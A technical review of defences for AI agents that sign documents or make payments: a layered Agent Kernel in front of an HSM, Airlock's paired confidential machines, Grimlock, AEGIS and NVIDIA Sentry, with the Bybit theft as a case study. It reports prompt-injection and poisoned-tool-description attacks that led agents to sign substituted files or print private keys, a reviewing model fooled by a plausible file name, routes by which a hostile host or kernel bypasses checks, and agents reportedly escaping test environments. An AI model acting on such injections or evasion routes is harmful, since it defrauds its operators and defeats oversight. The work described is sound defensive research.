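Here *k* is the key, *m* the message and *s* the signature. The hash is a short fingerprint of the message, 32 bytes long under the common SHA-256 standard. If the program computes the hash itself, the device receives only the hash and can't tell whether a payment order goes to account A or account B. Sending the whole order would not help much, because the device has no supplier register to check it against. The request also doesn't include what the operator asked for or what the agent has been reading.

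Custody of a key is therefore easy to confuse with authorisation of its use. Custody means that nobody can take *k* out of the device, and the hardware provides this by itself. Authorisation means that the device signs *m* only if the operator approved *m*. The request doesn't show whether the operator did, so a device that checks only for a valid session can't provide authorisation. Sambrook and Sovio call this a confused-deputy problem, because whoever wrote the text that steered the agent gains the keystore's full authority.

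The interface limits an HSM's ability to check what it signs more than the hardware does. An HSM with its own rules could parse a payment order and refuse to sign if the account is unknown, but PKCS#11 signing does not require this check.

### Five layers around the key

Sambrook and Sovio supply the missing facts by putting four layers of checks in front of the keystore. The Agent Kernel, a Python program that is not part of the operating system, applies these checks.

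| Layer | What it does | Where it runs in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Admits only agents that the operator has registered | Host |
| 2. Session | Ties the agent's identity, permissions and the user's request to a short-lived token | Host |
| 3. Fixed rules | Checks permitted tools, the quota, any approved hash and exposure to outside content | Host |
| 4. Semantic review | Asks a second language model whether the signature fits the user's request | Host |
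| 5. Keystore | Signs | A software emulator in the attack tests, a TPM in some others |

At the start of a conversation, the agent uses a one-time key to set up a shared secret and receives an encrypted token. The token contains the user's exact request, recorded before the agent reads anything else, so a later injection can't change it. In the tests, each token lasted 300 seconds and allowed up to 15 signatures. Sambrook and Sovio also attacked this layer directly, trying to replay a used handshake, alter the token, overwrite the user's request and exceed the signature quota, and all 80 attempts failed.

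The most important rule is in layer 3. Before the agent starts, the operator can register the hash *h\** of a document that the agent may sign. The Agent Kernel then applies this condition:

*Allow*(*m*) ⇒ Hash(*m*) = *h\**

The agent can't access the tool that registers hashes. Each registration replaces the previous one, so an old approval can't authorise a later signature.

Layer 3 also marks a session as tainted when the agent fetches a web page, and a tainted session needs human approval before it can sign. Reading a local file doesn't set the mark, on the grounds that the operator controls the folder. This seems too lenient, because a forged notice saved to a company folder was still written by the thief, and the agents in the benchmark read their tasks' documents and emails from local files. The operator can set the mark by hand, but has to remember to.

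The language model in layer 4 receives the user's request, the taint mark and a short description of the action (the tool, key handle, file name, size and start of the hash). It is not given the document or the agent's explanation, so injected prose can't reach it through either. The agent chooses the file name, however, so injected text could still reach the model there.

### Variant A and Variant B

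How much these layers guarantee depends on whether the operator knows the document in advance. Sambrook and Sovio illustrate this with two versions of the same programming job.

In Variant B, the operator has reviewed a finished patch and asks the agent only to apply and commit it. The operator registers the patch's hash. If injected text leads the agent to submit something else, the hashes differ and the Agent Kernel rejects the submission in under a millisecond, without consulting a model or a person.

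In Variant A, the operator asks the agent to find and fix a bug. The agent has to read the repository before it can write the patch, so nobody can register the patch's hash in advance. The reviewing model can block an obvious mismatch. Everything else goes to a person, and the system refuses if nobody answers in time.

Variant A uses the operator's knowledge through a human decision, and Variant B uses it through a hash. The hash only identifies the approved bytes, so a flaw that the operator missed would still get through.

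### The main experiment

The main experiment covers Variant B. Sambrook and Sovio took an injection template from AgentDojo, the benchmark Muruaga also used, and combined three user tasks with four attacker goals. Two goals were to get a different document signed in place of the right one, one was to get a file signed before the main task, and one was to make the agent print a private key. They ran each of the 12 combinations four times, for 48 runs per model in each mode. They used a system prompt to tell the models to follow all instructions, so that the models' own caution would not hide the effect of the checks.

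The baseline differed by goal. For the three signing goals, the key stayed behind the keystore interface and only the surrounding checks were off. For key theft, the agent had a file server containing a readable key.

| Group | Runs per mode | Attack success, baseline | Attack success, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 14.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48 | 22.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48 | 16.7% | 0% |
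| Signing a substituted document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Signing another file first | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Printing the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All runs | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

The central finding is in the baseline column, where the agent could not read the key but still used it for the attacker in 18 of 108 attacks across the three signing goals. The models failed in different ways. Qwen signed a substituted document in 11 of 24 runs and never printed the key, while DeepSeek signed one in 1 of 24 runs but printed the key in 6 of 12.

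The zeros are less informative because they follow from the design, as Sambrook and Sovio say. A hash comparison rejects a different document whatever the model does, and key theft failed because the protected setup had no key file to print. The runs therefore mainly confirm that the program implements the design.

They excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, because it followed only 1 of 48 injections without any protection. That makes sense for testing the checks, since there was almost nothing to block, but it means the 18.1% figure doesn't estimate how often agents in general would fall for such an attack, especially as the system prompt encouraged obedience.

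Each of the three models had four legitimate tasks to do both with and without protection, making 24 runs. The models attempted 20 of these and completed all 20, ten in each mode. The other four were email tasks in which gpt-oss-120b stopped before signing, with or without the checks. Ten protected runs is a small sample, and one kind of task needed human approval, which the test program gave automatically.

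### When nobody has registered a hash

Sambrook and Sovio tested the harder case with a different attack, in which a compromised tool server puts instructions in the tool descriptions that the agent reads. On MCPTox, a published collection of such attacks, the three models complied in 37% to 48% of cases. When rewritten for signing tools, the attacks worked in only 3% to 9% of cases, so the researchers wrote three stronger ones. These succeeded in 17 of 27 baseline runs and in none of the runs where the operator had registered a hash.

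When no hash was registered, attacks that substituted a harmless-sounding file succeeded in 86.7% of runs with gpt-oss-120b and 100% with DeepSeek. Requiring human approval reduced both figures to zero. The reviewing model contributed nothing to the reduction, since it approved all 264 signing requests.

But no person contributed either, since each request timed out unanswered and failed. In the test of legitimate work, the program approved such requests automatically. Neither test shows whether a real operator would notice the wrong document, and Variant A's guarantee depends on that. The prototype also doesn't limit how many requests it sends to the operator, so an attacker could try to wear the operator down.

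The researchers then tested the reviewing model alone. The user had asked for a signature on a file called "contract.txt". When the attack substituted "appendix_b.txt", the reviewer reduced attack success from 90% to zero. When the substitute was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the reviewer blocked none of 60 trials. Attack success was 80.0% with gpt-oss-120b and 66.7% with DeepSeek, close to the baselines of 76.7% and 73.3%. The reviewer was judging whether the name looked plausible, and an attacker can pick a plausible name. Sambrook and Sovio keep the reviewer only because it spares the operator some approval requests when the attack is crude.

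### The hardware and its speed

The attack benchmark ran on SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates an HSM but offers no protection against tampering. A real TPM, an Infineon SLB9670, passed the integration tests and was used for timing measurements, but the benchmark did not run on it. Sambrook and Sovio expect the same success rates on the TPM because the first four layers don't depend on the device. That is reasonable for the signing attacks, but the benchmark doesn't show how well a physical device resists key extraction.

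With the reviewing model off, a signature took about 10 milliseconds on the emulator and 350 on the TPM. With it on, signatures took 1.07 and 1.41 seconds. When 20 agents shared the TPM, the average wait was 31 seconds even without the reviewer, and 67 of 100 calls failed because session tokens expired before the chip had finished. A company could accept these delays for occasional contracts or payments, but not for signing every request to a web service, a use the researchers rule out.

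A one-line convenience setting lets Git, the standard tool for tracking software changes, use the keystore directly. This protects the key but skips the first four layers, so an agent that can run shell commands can get unchecked signatures if Git uses the agent's key. The researchers therefore insist on separate keys for people and agents.

### Bybit: genuine signatures on a falsified transaction

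The largest known failure of this kind involved no AI agent. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) holds North Korea responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on or about 21 February 2025. It does not explain how the thieves obtained the signatures, so that information has to come from the forensic and technical reports.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet made by a company called Safe. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that moved funds only when three of six authorised people had signed, according to Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack*. That day, the signers meant to approve a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets.

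According to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, the thieves first infected a Safe developer's laptop and used its active login tokens to get into the company's Amazon account. They then altered a script on Safe's website. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) quotes the interim report of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated for Bybit. Sygnia found the altered script on every computer used for the signing, but no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Two minutes after the malicious transaction went through, the thieves put a clean script back.

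According to the reconstruction in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), when a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the script saved a copy of the real transaction and sent a different one to be signed. It then restored the original details and attached the new signature to them.

The decisive change was to the "operation" field, from 0 to 1. A value of 0 makes the wallet call another program in the ordinary way, while 1 makes it run that program's code as if it were the wallet's own. The thieves' code overwrote the address at which the wallet looked up its instructions, and from then on the thieves controlled the wallet. The wallet had correctly checked the three signatures, which were genuine because, as Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) notes, nobody had stolen the keys.

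### What the signing devices displayed

The web page showed the routine transfer, but the signing devices received the altered transaction. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign and used a Ledger device. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said that the page looked correct and that he did not verify the data on the device before signing.

It is less certain what he would have seen there. Some devices can list the fields of a wallet transaction, including the destination and the operation, but others can display only a hash, so the user has to sign without seeing those details. Rivas and colleagues reconstruct how the transaction would look on a Trezor, a competing device, so their images are not a record of Bybit's screens. Safeheron, a company that sells custody software, writes that Zhou's Ledger displayed only some technical parameters, not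 the complete transaction. Cyfrin notes that the Ledger Flex can display both the hashes and the full data, but this matters only if the signers had that model.

The devices therefore probably displayed either the altered fields or a hash of them. There is no evidence that they displayed the routine transfer. Signs of the change may have been on the screen, but in a form few people could read. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) judges that most users would find such a change nearly impossible to spot among the encoded values. The thieves had also given their function the name and format of an ordinary transfer. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had legitimately used operation 1 for a similar-looking transaction in January.

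### What would have supplied the missing fact

The Bybit case confirms that custody doesn't imply authorisation. It is also a bad sign for Variant A, which falls back on a person, because three people at Bybit approved the wrong thing. Their approvals were not independent, since all three relied on the same website. Applying Wu and colleagues' counting method would show that whoever controlled the website's script controlled what every signer was told.

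A registered hash would have stopped the theft if someone had computed it from the intended transfer without using Safe's website, and if the wallet or the devices had enforced it. A hash copied from the website would have been useless, because the script could have supplied the one for the altered transaction. CertiK recommends a weaker version that relies on the signer to check, for every transaction, that the code on the signing device matches one computed by a second device.

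Ledger argues for putting the rules inside the HSM. Its product reads the transaction there, checks it against a list of permitted destinations and sends the details over an encrypted channel to separate devices, where the approvers read them. Ledger sells this system, so its claim that a similar attack "would not be possible" deserves some caution. Still, with a correctly maintained list, the HSM would have rejected the thieves' unknown program without anyone having to read the encoded data. The trusted set would then include the software that interprets transactions and the people who can change the list.

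Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers. Signers could read its transactions, and it would have no operation 1 to abuse. The execution-finality drafts are closer to Ledger's approach, in that isolated hardware checks the agent's action itself.

### The invoice with the key in an HSM

Suppose the bank pays any order signed with the company's key. The key is in an HSM, and the Agent Kernel runs on an ordinary host.

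If the forged notice deceives only the model, a registered hash protects the money. Sambrook and Sovio suggest committing to the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. The company then has to get those details from another source, such as a purchase order and the supplier register. If the agent prepares the payment order from what it reads, the outcome depends on the person who approves the order, as in Variant A.

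A compromised orchestrator is harder to assess. In the prototype, a trusted program called the runner registers the hashes before it starts the agent's loop. An attacker who controls the runner can register an order to B. If the company keeps the runner separate from the rest of the orchestrator, the attacker can only submit orders that the Agent Kernel rejects.

Signing does help against a hostile payment service. If the service changes account A to account B after the order is signed, the signature no longer matches and the bank rejects the order. Under AARM, the same change would have gone through.

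An attacker who controls the host operating system can bypass these checks. The attacker can replace the registered hash with one for an order to B, or read the keystore's PIN from memory and call the HSM directly. The HSM receives a valid login, a valid handle and 32 bytes, and signs. The bank verifies the signature and sends €4,200 to the thief. The limit of 15 signatures doesn't help, because the host enforces that too. The attacker can also edit the prototype's log, which is an ordinary file.

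Disconnecting the HSM prevents new signatures, as disconnecting the laptop does at AL2, but it doesn't invalidate existing ones. An attacker with an hour's access to the host could have the HSM sign a hundred payment orders, then send them to the bank over the following weeks, unless the orders expire or the bank requires a fresh challenge for each.

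## Airlock: enforcing policy when the host operating system is hostile

Sambrook and Sovio's checks run on an ordinary host, so whoever controls its operating system can bypass them. *Airlock*, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the checks where neither the host nor the agent should be able to alter them. The agent runs in one confidential virtual machine, and the software that supervises it runs in another. (He and Yu call one of their components an airlock too, but the designs are unrelated.)

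Abdollahi and colleagues adapted OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under a policy. OpenShell's supervisor decides which connections an agent may open and adds passwords to approved requests. A small program called the broker runs beside the agent, intercepts its connection attempts and forwards them to the supervisor. In Airlock, the broker stays in the agent's machine, where an attacker may take it over. The supervisor moves to the second machine, called the Airlock machine, along with the programs that create agents and receive the user's policies.

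### Three places for the supervisor

The paper compares three placements, which fail under different attacks.

| Where the supervisor runs | Attacker controls the host | Attacker controls the agent's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| On the host | Fails | Fails if the agent shares the host's kernel, otherwise holds until the agent escapes its virtual machine |
| Beside the agent in one confidential machine | Holds | Fails |
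| In its own confidential machine | Holds | Holds |

AARM's kernel version and Tracekit Box use the first placement. The second placement keeps the host out, but the agent and its supervisor run on the same kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel can read the passwords, change the policy and rewrite the log. The Agent Authenticator has this weakness at level AL3 if the authenticator and the agent share a machine.

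With the third placement, an attacker who controls the agent's kernel still has to break into another machine. But virtual machines normally get their disk and network from the host, and the usual way to connect two of them also goes through the host. Most of the engineering work in Airlock is to replace that route.

### How the firmware pairs the machines

Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), whose memory-controlling firmware is called the Realm Management Monitor. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) added memory that two confidential machines can share without exposing it to the host. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) then added rules about which parties may share memory, in a system called MICA. Standard CCA lets software inside a confidential machine share memory with the host at any time, so one carelessly written or malicious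 program can leak everything. In MICA, a confidential machine gives the firmware a policy that lists its permitted channels. Once the firmware has accepted the policy, neither the machine nor the host can change it.

Airlock uses these rules to pair its two machines:

1. The agent's machine starts with a policy on its kernel's command line. The policy permits one peer, the Airlock machine, and identifies it by the fingerprint of its initial software.
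2. The Airlock machine starts and receives its own policy from the user. That policy gives the fingerprint of the agent's machine.
3. Both kernels upload their policies. The firmware compares the fingerprints with its own measurements and checks that the policies describe the same shared memory. Both must also mark the agent's machine as restricted, which bars it from sharing memory with the host.
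4. The firmware opens the shared memory to these two machines only, and removes any memory that the agent's machine was sharing with the host.

The two policies arrive by different routes for a good reason. In simplified form, the fingerprints are:

*F*(Airlock) = Hash(software of the Airlock machine)

*F*(agent) = Hash(software of the agent's machine, policy containing *F*(Airlock))

If the Airlock machine's fingerprint also covered its policy, each fingerprint would depend on the other and nobody could compute either. The firmware therefore measures the policy separately, after start-up.

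A remote verifier needs only the Airlock machine's attestation, in which the firmware certifies the machine's software and its accepted policy. The attestation shows which software supervises the agent, which machine it is paired with, that no third party can access the shared memory, and that the agent's machine is restricted. The company should check the attestation before handing over the bank credential. Otherwise a hostile host could start a fake Airlock machine and collect the credential.

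The agent's machine needs the host's help to start, so it runs without these restrictions until it uploads its policy. This gap seems tolerable because the machine loads its main file system through the shared memory, so the agent's software is not available until the pairing is complete.

### A file request

Suppose the agent opens the file containing supplier A's invoice. The agent's machine has no disk, so its kernel writes a request into the shared memory, in a format Linux already uses for file systems run by ordinary programs.

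The Airlock machine then needs a signal that a request is waiting. The host normally delivers such signals, so it can observe, forge or suppress them. Airlock adds a firmware call that bypasses the host. Each virtual processor has a few registers for pending interrupts. The firmware reserves one, reports one fewer to the host, and clears the reserved register whenever the host takes control. If the Airlock machine is running on another core, the firmware interrupts that core at once. Otherwise it delivers the signal when the host next runs the machine. The firmware permits a signal only if both policies allow it, and rejects any attempt by the host to inject one.

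On the test board, the signals are only partly hidden, because the host can still detect that one is coming. Abdollahi and colleagues rely on a newer interrupt controller, GICv5, to prevent this, and expect future CCA chips to include it.

A program in the Airlock machine picks up the request and finds the file, without following links that lead outside the agent's folder. It then checks the request with the file policy engine. If the engine allows the request, the program copies the file's contents into the shared memory and signals back. It also queues a log record. The log contains every creation, renaming and deletion, but combines the reads and writes of each open file into one record.

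The file policy's weak point is that its rules depend on which user account made the request, and the agent's kernel supplies that information. The engine holds broad rules for the machine's administrator account and narrower ones for the agent's account. A hostile kernel could label the agent's requests as the administrator's, so an attacker who controls the kernel could probably reach everything the broad rules allow. A user who wants to keep a file from a fully compromised agent should therefore leave it out of the folder or forbid every account from accessing it.

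### A network request

Next, the agent calls the bank. The broker catches the attempt and forwards it through the shared memory to the supervisor, which checks the destination and the type of web request against the network policy. The agent has only a fake credential, so if the policy allows the request, the supervisor substitutes the real one and sends the request through a network card that the host has assigned to the Airlock machine.

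An attacker who controls the agent's kernel can bypass the broker, but the shared memory still connects only to the Airlock machine. The supervisor treats everything that arrives as untrusted and checks it against the policy. The credential could still leak if a permitted service repeats it in a reply, since some services echo a request's headers.

The Airlock machine must also log each new encrypted web connection outside the computer before the connection opens. It sends the record to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and waits for a signed receipt. The agent doesn't have to wait for file records, which are sent every two seconds by default. Each record includes a hash of the previous one. The Airlock machine's attestation covers the key used to write to the ledger, so a verifier can tell which software produced the entries.

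An attacker who later takes over the Airlock machine could erase only the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups from the log. But the log records where each connection went and not what the agent sent, so a payment to A and a payment to B would both appear as a connection to the bank.

### What the design trusts and what it promises

The threat model in *Airlock* is a demanding one. The attacker can run any code in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and may also control the host operating system, the hypervisor and other virtual machines. The compromised agent and host may cooperate. The trusted set is:

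*T* = {hardware, platform firmware with its modifications, everything in the Airlock machine}

"Everything" includes that machine's Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy engines, the programs that serve files and connections, and the logging service. The paper also assumes that the user chooses the right policy, that policies and credentials arrive by an authenticated route, and that the verifier knows the correct fingerprints. The log guarantee also depends on Azure's ledger.

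If these assumptions hold, the paper offers four guarantees:

- Policy enforcement: file and network requests through the shared channel remain subject to the Airlock machine's policy after the agent's machine is compromised.
- Credential isolation: the agent's machine can't directly read credentials kept in the Airlock machine, which uses them only for approved requests.
- Channel protection: the host can't read or alter what the two machines exchange, or impersonate either of them.
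- Audit integrity: the agent can't prevent or change log entries, and earlier entries survive a later compromise of the Airlock machine.

Airlock does not cover physical attacks, flaws in the underlying hardware or firmware, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, or misuse of services that the policy permits. It reduces but does not eliminate hidden channels between the agent and the host. For example, the agent's machine still hands control to the host when it accesses certain simulated device registers, and it could encode data in those accesses. A hostile host could then send the company's documents anywhere, but it could not obtain the bank credential this way because the agent's machine never receives it.

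Data on disk needs separate protection, because a hostile host could alter it or restore an old copy. In a trial, ShieldFS, a file system that detects both, cut the speed of large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. Abdollahi and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the test board's lack of hardware support for encryption.

The firmware changes are fairly small. MICA adds 3,723 lines to the Realm Management Monitor, about 7%, and Airlock's signalling adds 629. The Airlock machine's kernel is a bigger concern. By default, it processes the agent's network messages itself, because this is faster than using a separate program. A bug in the message-processing code could therefore give a hostile agent direct control of the kernel, whereas with a separate program the agent would first gain control of only an ordinary program.

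### Measurements

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with simpler arrangements on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small Arm computer. The baseline for signals is to pass them through the host. The baseline for sockets (the connections programs use to exchange data) is two programs in the same confidential machine, and the baseline for files is an agent's machine with its own disk.

| Test | Baseline | Airlock |
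|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply, median | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and reply | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | – | 51–70% lower |
| Large direct reads from disk | – | 3–6% slower |
| Small direct writes to disk | – | 13% lower throughput |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | – | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the latency |
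| Whole agent task, mean | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |

Even the slowest socket throughput, 4.1 gigabits per second, exceeds the 2.5 gigabits per second that the board's network card can carry, so the card would usually limit the agent's outside traffic before the drop in socket throughput did. The overhead of forced writes matters more for programs such as databases, which have to be sure that each change has reached the disk.

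The last row comes from 12 agent tasks, which the researchers ran six times in each arrangement. Local work time rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the agent spent most of each task waiting for the language model. The 7% overall increase is approximate because the agent took a different number of steps each time. On the disk-heavy tasks, Airlock was 4% faster. Logging to Azure raised the mean to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for its receipt.

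None of these tests included an attack. The researchers argue from the design that the system is secure. They did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

### What the test board cannot show

The Radxa's processor doesn't support CCA, so the researchers checked that Airlock's functions work in QEMU, a program that imitates CCA hardware. They measured speed on the board, without CCA's protection, because QEMU's timings don't reflect the speed of real hardware.

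*OpenCCA* (Bertschi and Shinde, 2025) describes the software that lets the board imitate CCA. A real CCA chip checks whether the program accessing a piece of memory belongs to the part of the system that owns it, but the board does not. OpenCCA runs the confidential machines in the same hardware domain as the host, tracks the difference between them in software, and substitutes dummy registers for the ones the board lacks. Bertschi and Shinde say it does not aim to enforce CCA's security. A hostile host on the board could presumably read the memory that Airlock is supposed to keep from it.

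No test has shown real hardware keeping a hostile host out of Airlock. The QEMU tests are evidence that the firmware logic works, but they can't reveal a defect in a chip's memory checks or a leak through its caches.

The speeds could be too high or too low. Real memory checks would add delays that don't occur on the board, but OpenCCA also slows the board down by clearing the processor's record of memory addresses at every switch between the host and the confidential side's firmware. Abdollahi and colleagues expect Airlock to have less overhead on production chips, mainly because newer interrupt controllers could deliver signals from disks and network cards without involving the host.

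It is not entirely clear whether chips with CCA exist yet. *Airlock* reports in its implementation section that no commercial CCA processor was available, but its conclusion names NVIDIA's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as suitable platforms. Tom's Hardware reports that Vera includes CCA, and Microsoft says its Cobalt 200 does too. Microsoft (2026) announced an early preview of virtual machines on the Cobalt 200 at its Build conference.

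Both statements in the paper may be right, since researchers can't necessarily use every chip on the market. Airlock needs modified firmware, and Bertschi and Shinde looked specifically for a board that its maker had not locked. A customer who rents a virtual machine can't replace the firmware beneath it, so the cloud provider would have to offer Airlock. The customer would then depend on attestation to confirm that the provider, which is partly distrusted in this design, had installed the right version of the firmware. On Intel and AMD processors, Airlock would need those companies' cooperation.

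### Grimlock: separate machines, but a trusted kernel

The games company Roblox proposed a similar separation in May 2026. *Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own confidential virtual machine and runs a proxy in another on the same host. Small kernel programs (eBPF, which one version of AARM also uses) redirect all of the agent's traffic to the proxy.

Grimlock is mainly for agents that talk to agents on other computers. The two proxies first set up an ordinary encrypted connection and then compute a value that is unique to it:

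*cb* = Exporter(TLS, label, ctx)

The context *ctx* includes a fresh number, the intended recipient and the permissions requested. The receiving side's hardware signs evidence containing a hash of *cb*. A verifier checks this evidence and issues a short-lived token for that connection. The receiving proxy releases the message to its agent only after checking the token. An attacker therefore can't present genuine evidence from one machine on a connection to another. Gu and colleagues analysed this attack on TLS services.

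Airlock has no equivalent of Grimlock's mechanism for communication between agents. Its advantage is in preventing bypass, because the firmware enforces the restriction without relying on the agent's kernel. Grimlock's redirection does depend on a kernel, and the paper doesn't make clear which one. If it is the kernel of the agent's machine, an agent that takes it over can remove the redirection. If it is the host's, the design has to trust the host. Grimlock treats the host's network and surrounding infrastructure as untrusted, and trusts a confidential machine once attestation has confirmed its software, but it does not consider an agent that breaks into that machine's kernel later.

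Grimlock also covers only network traffic, whereas Airlock controls files as well. The paper is a short design proposal without measurements.

### AEGIS: attesting what the agent did

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "attestation" in a different sense. Its system, AEGIS, is for agents on scientific supercomputers, where many users share storage and processors. The threat it addresses is an agent with valid credentials that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in shared data. Checking which software the agent runs would not help, because the software is genuine.

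AEGIS therefore checks each agent's behaviour against a profile of the files, destinations, tools and data volumes that its task requires. A program on each computer records the agent's system calls through eBPF and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. If the summary shows a violation, the verifier can have the job scheduler slow the agent down, cut its access to files, suspend it or end the job.

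In tests on a real server, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. The median delay was about half a second, roughly as expected because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. By then the agent had sent between 50 and 519 bytes. That is a small loss from a large scientific dataset, but a payment order could easily fit in 519 bytes, so a system that responds afterwards is much less useful for irreversible actions.

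Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the recording program and the scheduler are trustworthy, so AEGIS is one of the designs that trust the host. Unlike Airlock, it compares agents with one another. Its verifier raises an alarm if one agent writes to a shared location and another soon reads from it, which can reveal two hijacked agents passing data even when each looks harmless by itself. An operator could combine the two by feeding Airlock's logs to a similar verifier, though nobody has built such a system.

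### The invoice with the agent's kernel and the host both compromised

Suppose an attacker controls the host operating system and the kernel of the agent's machine. The bank credential is in the Airlock machine, and the network policy lets the agent use the bank's payment interface.

The attacker can't read the credential, change the policy, or connect the agent's machine to the network by another route. The host can still stop the Airlock machine, and then the supplier goes unpaid. The agent's machine can also leak the invoice to the host through a hidden channel, and the host can pass it on to the thief.

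The attacker needs none of this to steal the money. The agent's machine sends the bank a request to pay €4,200 to account B. The destination and type of request are both permitted, so the supervisor inserts the real credential, waits for the ledger's receipt and forwards the request, and the bank pays the thief. All four guarantees have held, but the supervisor has acted as a confused deputy, and the loss counts as misuse of a permitted service. A model deceived by the forged notice could cause the same loss without anyone compromising a kernel.

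To prevent it, the rule that compares each payment with the supplier register and open invoices has to run inside the Airlock machine. Abdollahi and colleagues write that Airlock can work alongside policies on tool calls, but their prototype checks only files and connections. The rule would have to read the account and amount from the request that actually goes to the bank. It would also need its own copy of the register, from a source that neither the agent nor the host can change.

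With such a rule, the supervisor would refuse the payment to B even though the attacker controls both operating systems. AARM's check fails if an attacker controls the machine it runs on, and so does the prototype of He and Yu's broker. The company would still depend on the software in the Airlock machine, which would also have to interpret payment requests correctly. An attacker who found a flaw in that software could use the credential to pay B directly. The ledger would still hold the entries from before the break-in, but later entries would be unreliable, including any record of the theft.

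## NVIDIA Sentry: enforcing policy from a separate network processor

Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor on the same processor and relies on firmware to keep them apart. NVIDIA's Sentry runs the check on a different processor, on a BlueField-4 network card, which is a data processing unit (DPU).

NVIDIA (2026) announced Sentry on 28 September in *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. The platform combines Sentry with OpenShell, the runtime that Abdollahi and colleagues moved into confidential machines. By late October, NVIDIA was calling the combination the OpenShell Reference Architecture. OpenShell is open-source software that also works on other companies' processors. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes Sentry as an optional reference design that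 needs supported hardware.

### How OpenShell and Sentry divide the work

NVIDIA (2026) lists four parts of OpenShell. The gateway manages sandboxes and their policies. Each sandbox confines one agent's files and processes. The supervisor, which Airlock also uses, runs outside the sandbox. The policy prover formally checks that a policy's permissions stay within limits set by the organisation. If those limits forbid writing to a certain code repository, the prover should reject any policy that allows it, whoever approved the policy.

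Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* explains that the sandbox's controls work through the kernel. Sentry is meant to keep enforcing policy even if an agent takes over the kernel. In *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, NVIDIA (2026) describes two main programs that run on the card. DOCA Tower is a proxy that inspects the agent's traffic in both directions. DOCA Argus reads the host's memory to see what is running.

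The card sits on the machine's only path to the model, and NVIDIA's diagram also connects it to the agent's tools and data. On the model path, Sentry can inspect the context that the orchestrator sends and the model's reply, without relying on the agent to report them. But a hostile orchestrator can pay account B without calling the model, so Sentry also has to check the traffic to the bank.

NVIDIA also claims that Sentry verifies an agent's identity and delegated authority, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. According to the AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's October post, Tower applies rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. These rules can depend on which container sent the request and whether its software matches an approved list. Other AI models check for unusual behaviour, either while the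 request waits or as it proceeds.

The design rules in NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* let such risk signals reduce an agent's authority but never increase it. This restriction is sensible because an attacker who fools the classifier still cannot do anything the fixed rules forbid.

If Sentry finds a violation, it can quarantine the agent, which NVIDIA says takes milliseconds. That time appears to be measured from detection, so a payment that went out before a parallel check finished would still be lost. Quarantine also can't stop a script already running on the host from deleting local files.

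### Why the card can outlast the host

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025), a deployment guide for the previous card, BlueField-3, explains the mechanism most clearly. The host is untrusted, and the card is a barrier between it and the network. The card has its own processor and memory and runs its own copy of Ubuntu Linux. Administrators manage the card through a separate controller, over a network reserved for management. The card appears to the host as a standard network card, and the host cannot access its management functions.

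If an agent escapes its sandbox and takes over the host's kernel, it can stop OpenShell's supervisor, but it can't write to the memory where Tower runs. The agent can send the card any traffic, or none, but the card applies its rules to everything that arrives.

This protection depends on configuration as well as hardware. The guide explicitly selects a "zero-trust" mode, so an operator who merely buys the card does not necessarily get the same separation. The trusted set is also fairly large:

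*S* = {policy software, the card's Linux and firmware, management controller, management servers, hardware}

In the guide's example, one ordinary server runs the firewall, the administrators' login machine and the three machines that control the cluster, all as virtual machines. An attacker who took over that server's operating system could probably reconfigure the cards. The design has therefore replaced the agent's host in the TCB with another host, which is still an improvement because the agent doesn't run there.

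The guide also requires the management controllers of all the cards that the software manages to share one root password. Under Wu, Wang and Zhang's counting method, those cards form a single trust domain, because anyone with the password and access to the management network can control all of them.

The administrators must therefore be trusted too. Sentry mainly defends against an agent that has taken control of its host, whereas Airlock is also meant to protect the customer from the host's operator.

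### What crosses the card

A network card can block only what passes through it.

| Action | Does it pass through the DPU? |
|---|---|
| Request to a remote model | Yes |
| Payment order to the bank | Yes, if the host has no other network connection |
| Reading a file on network storage | Yes, if the storage connection uses the card |
| Deleting a file on a disk attached directly to the host | No |
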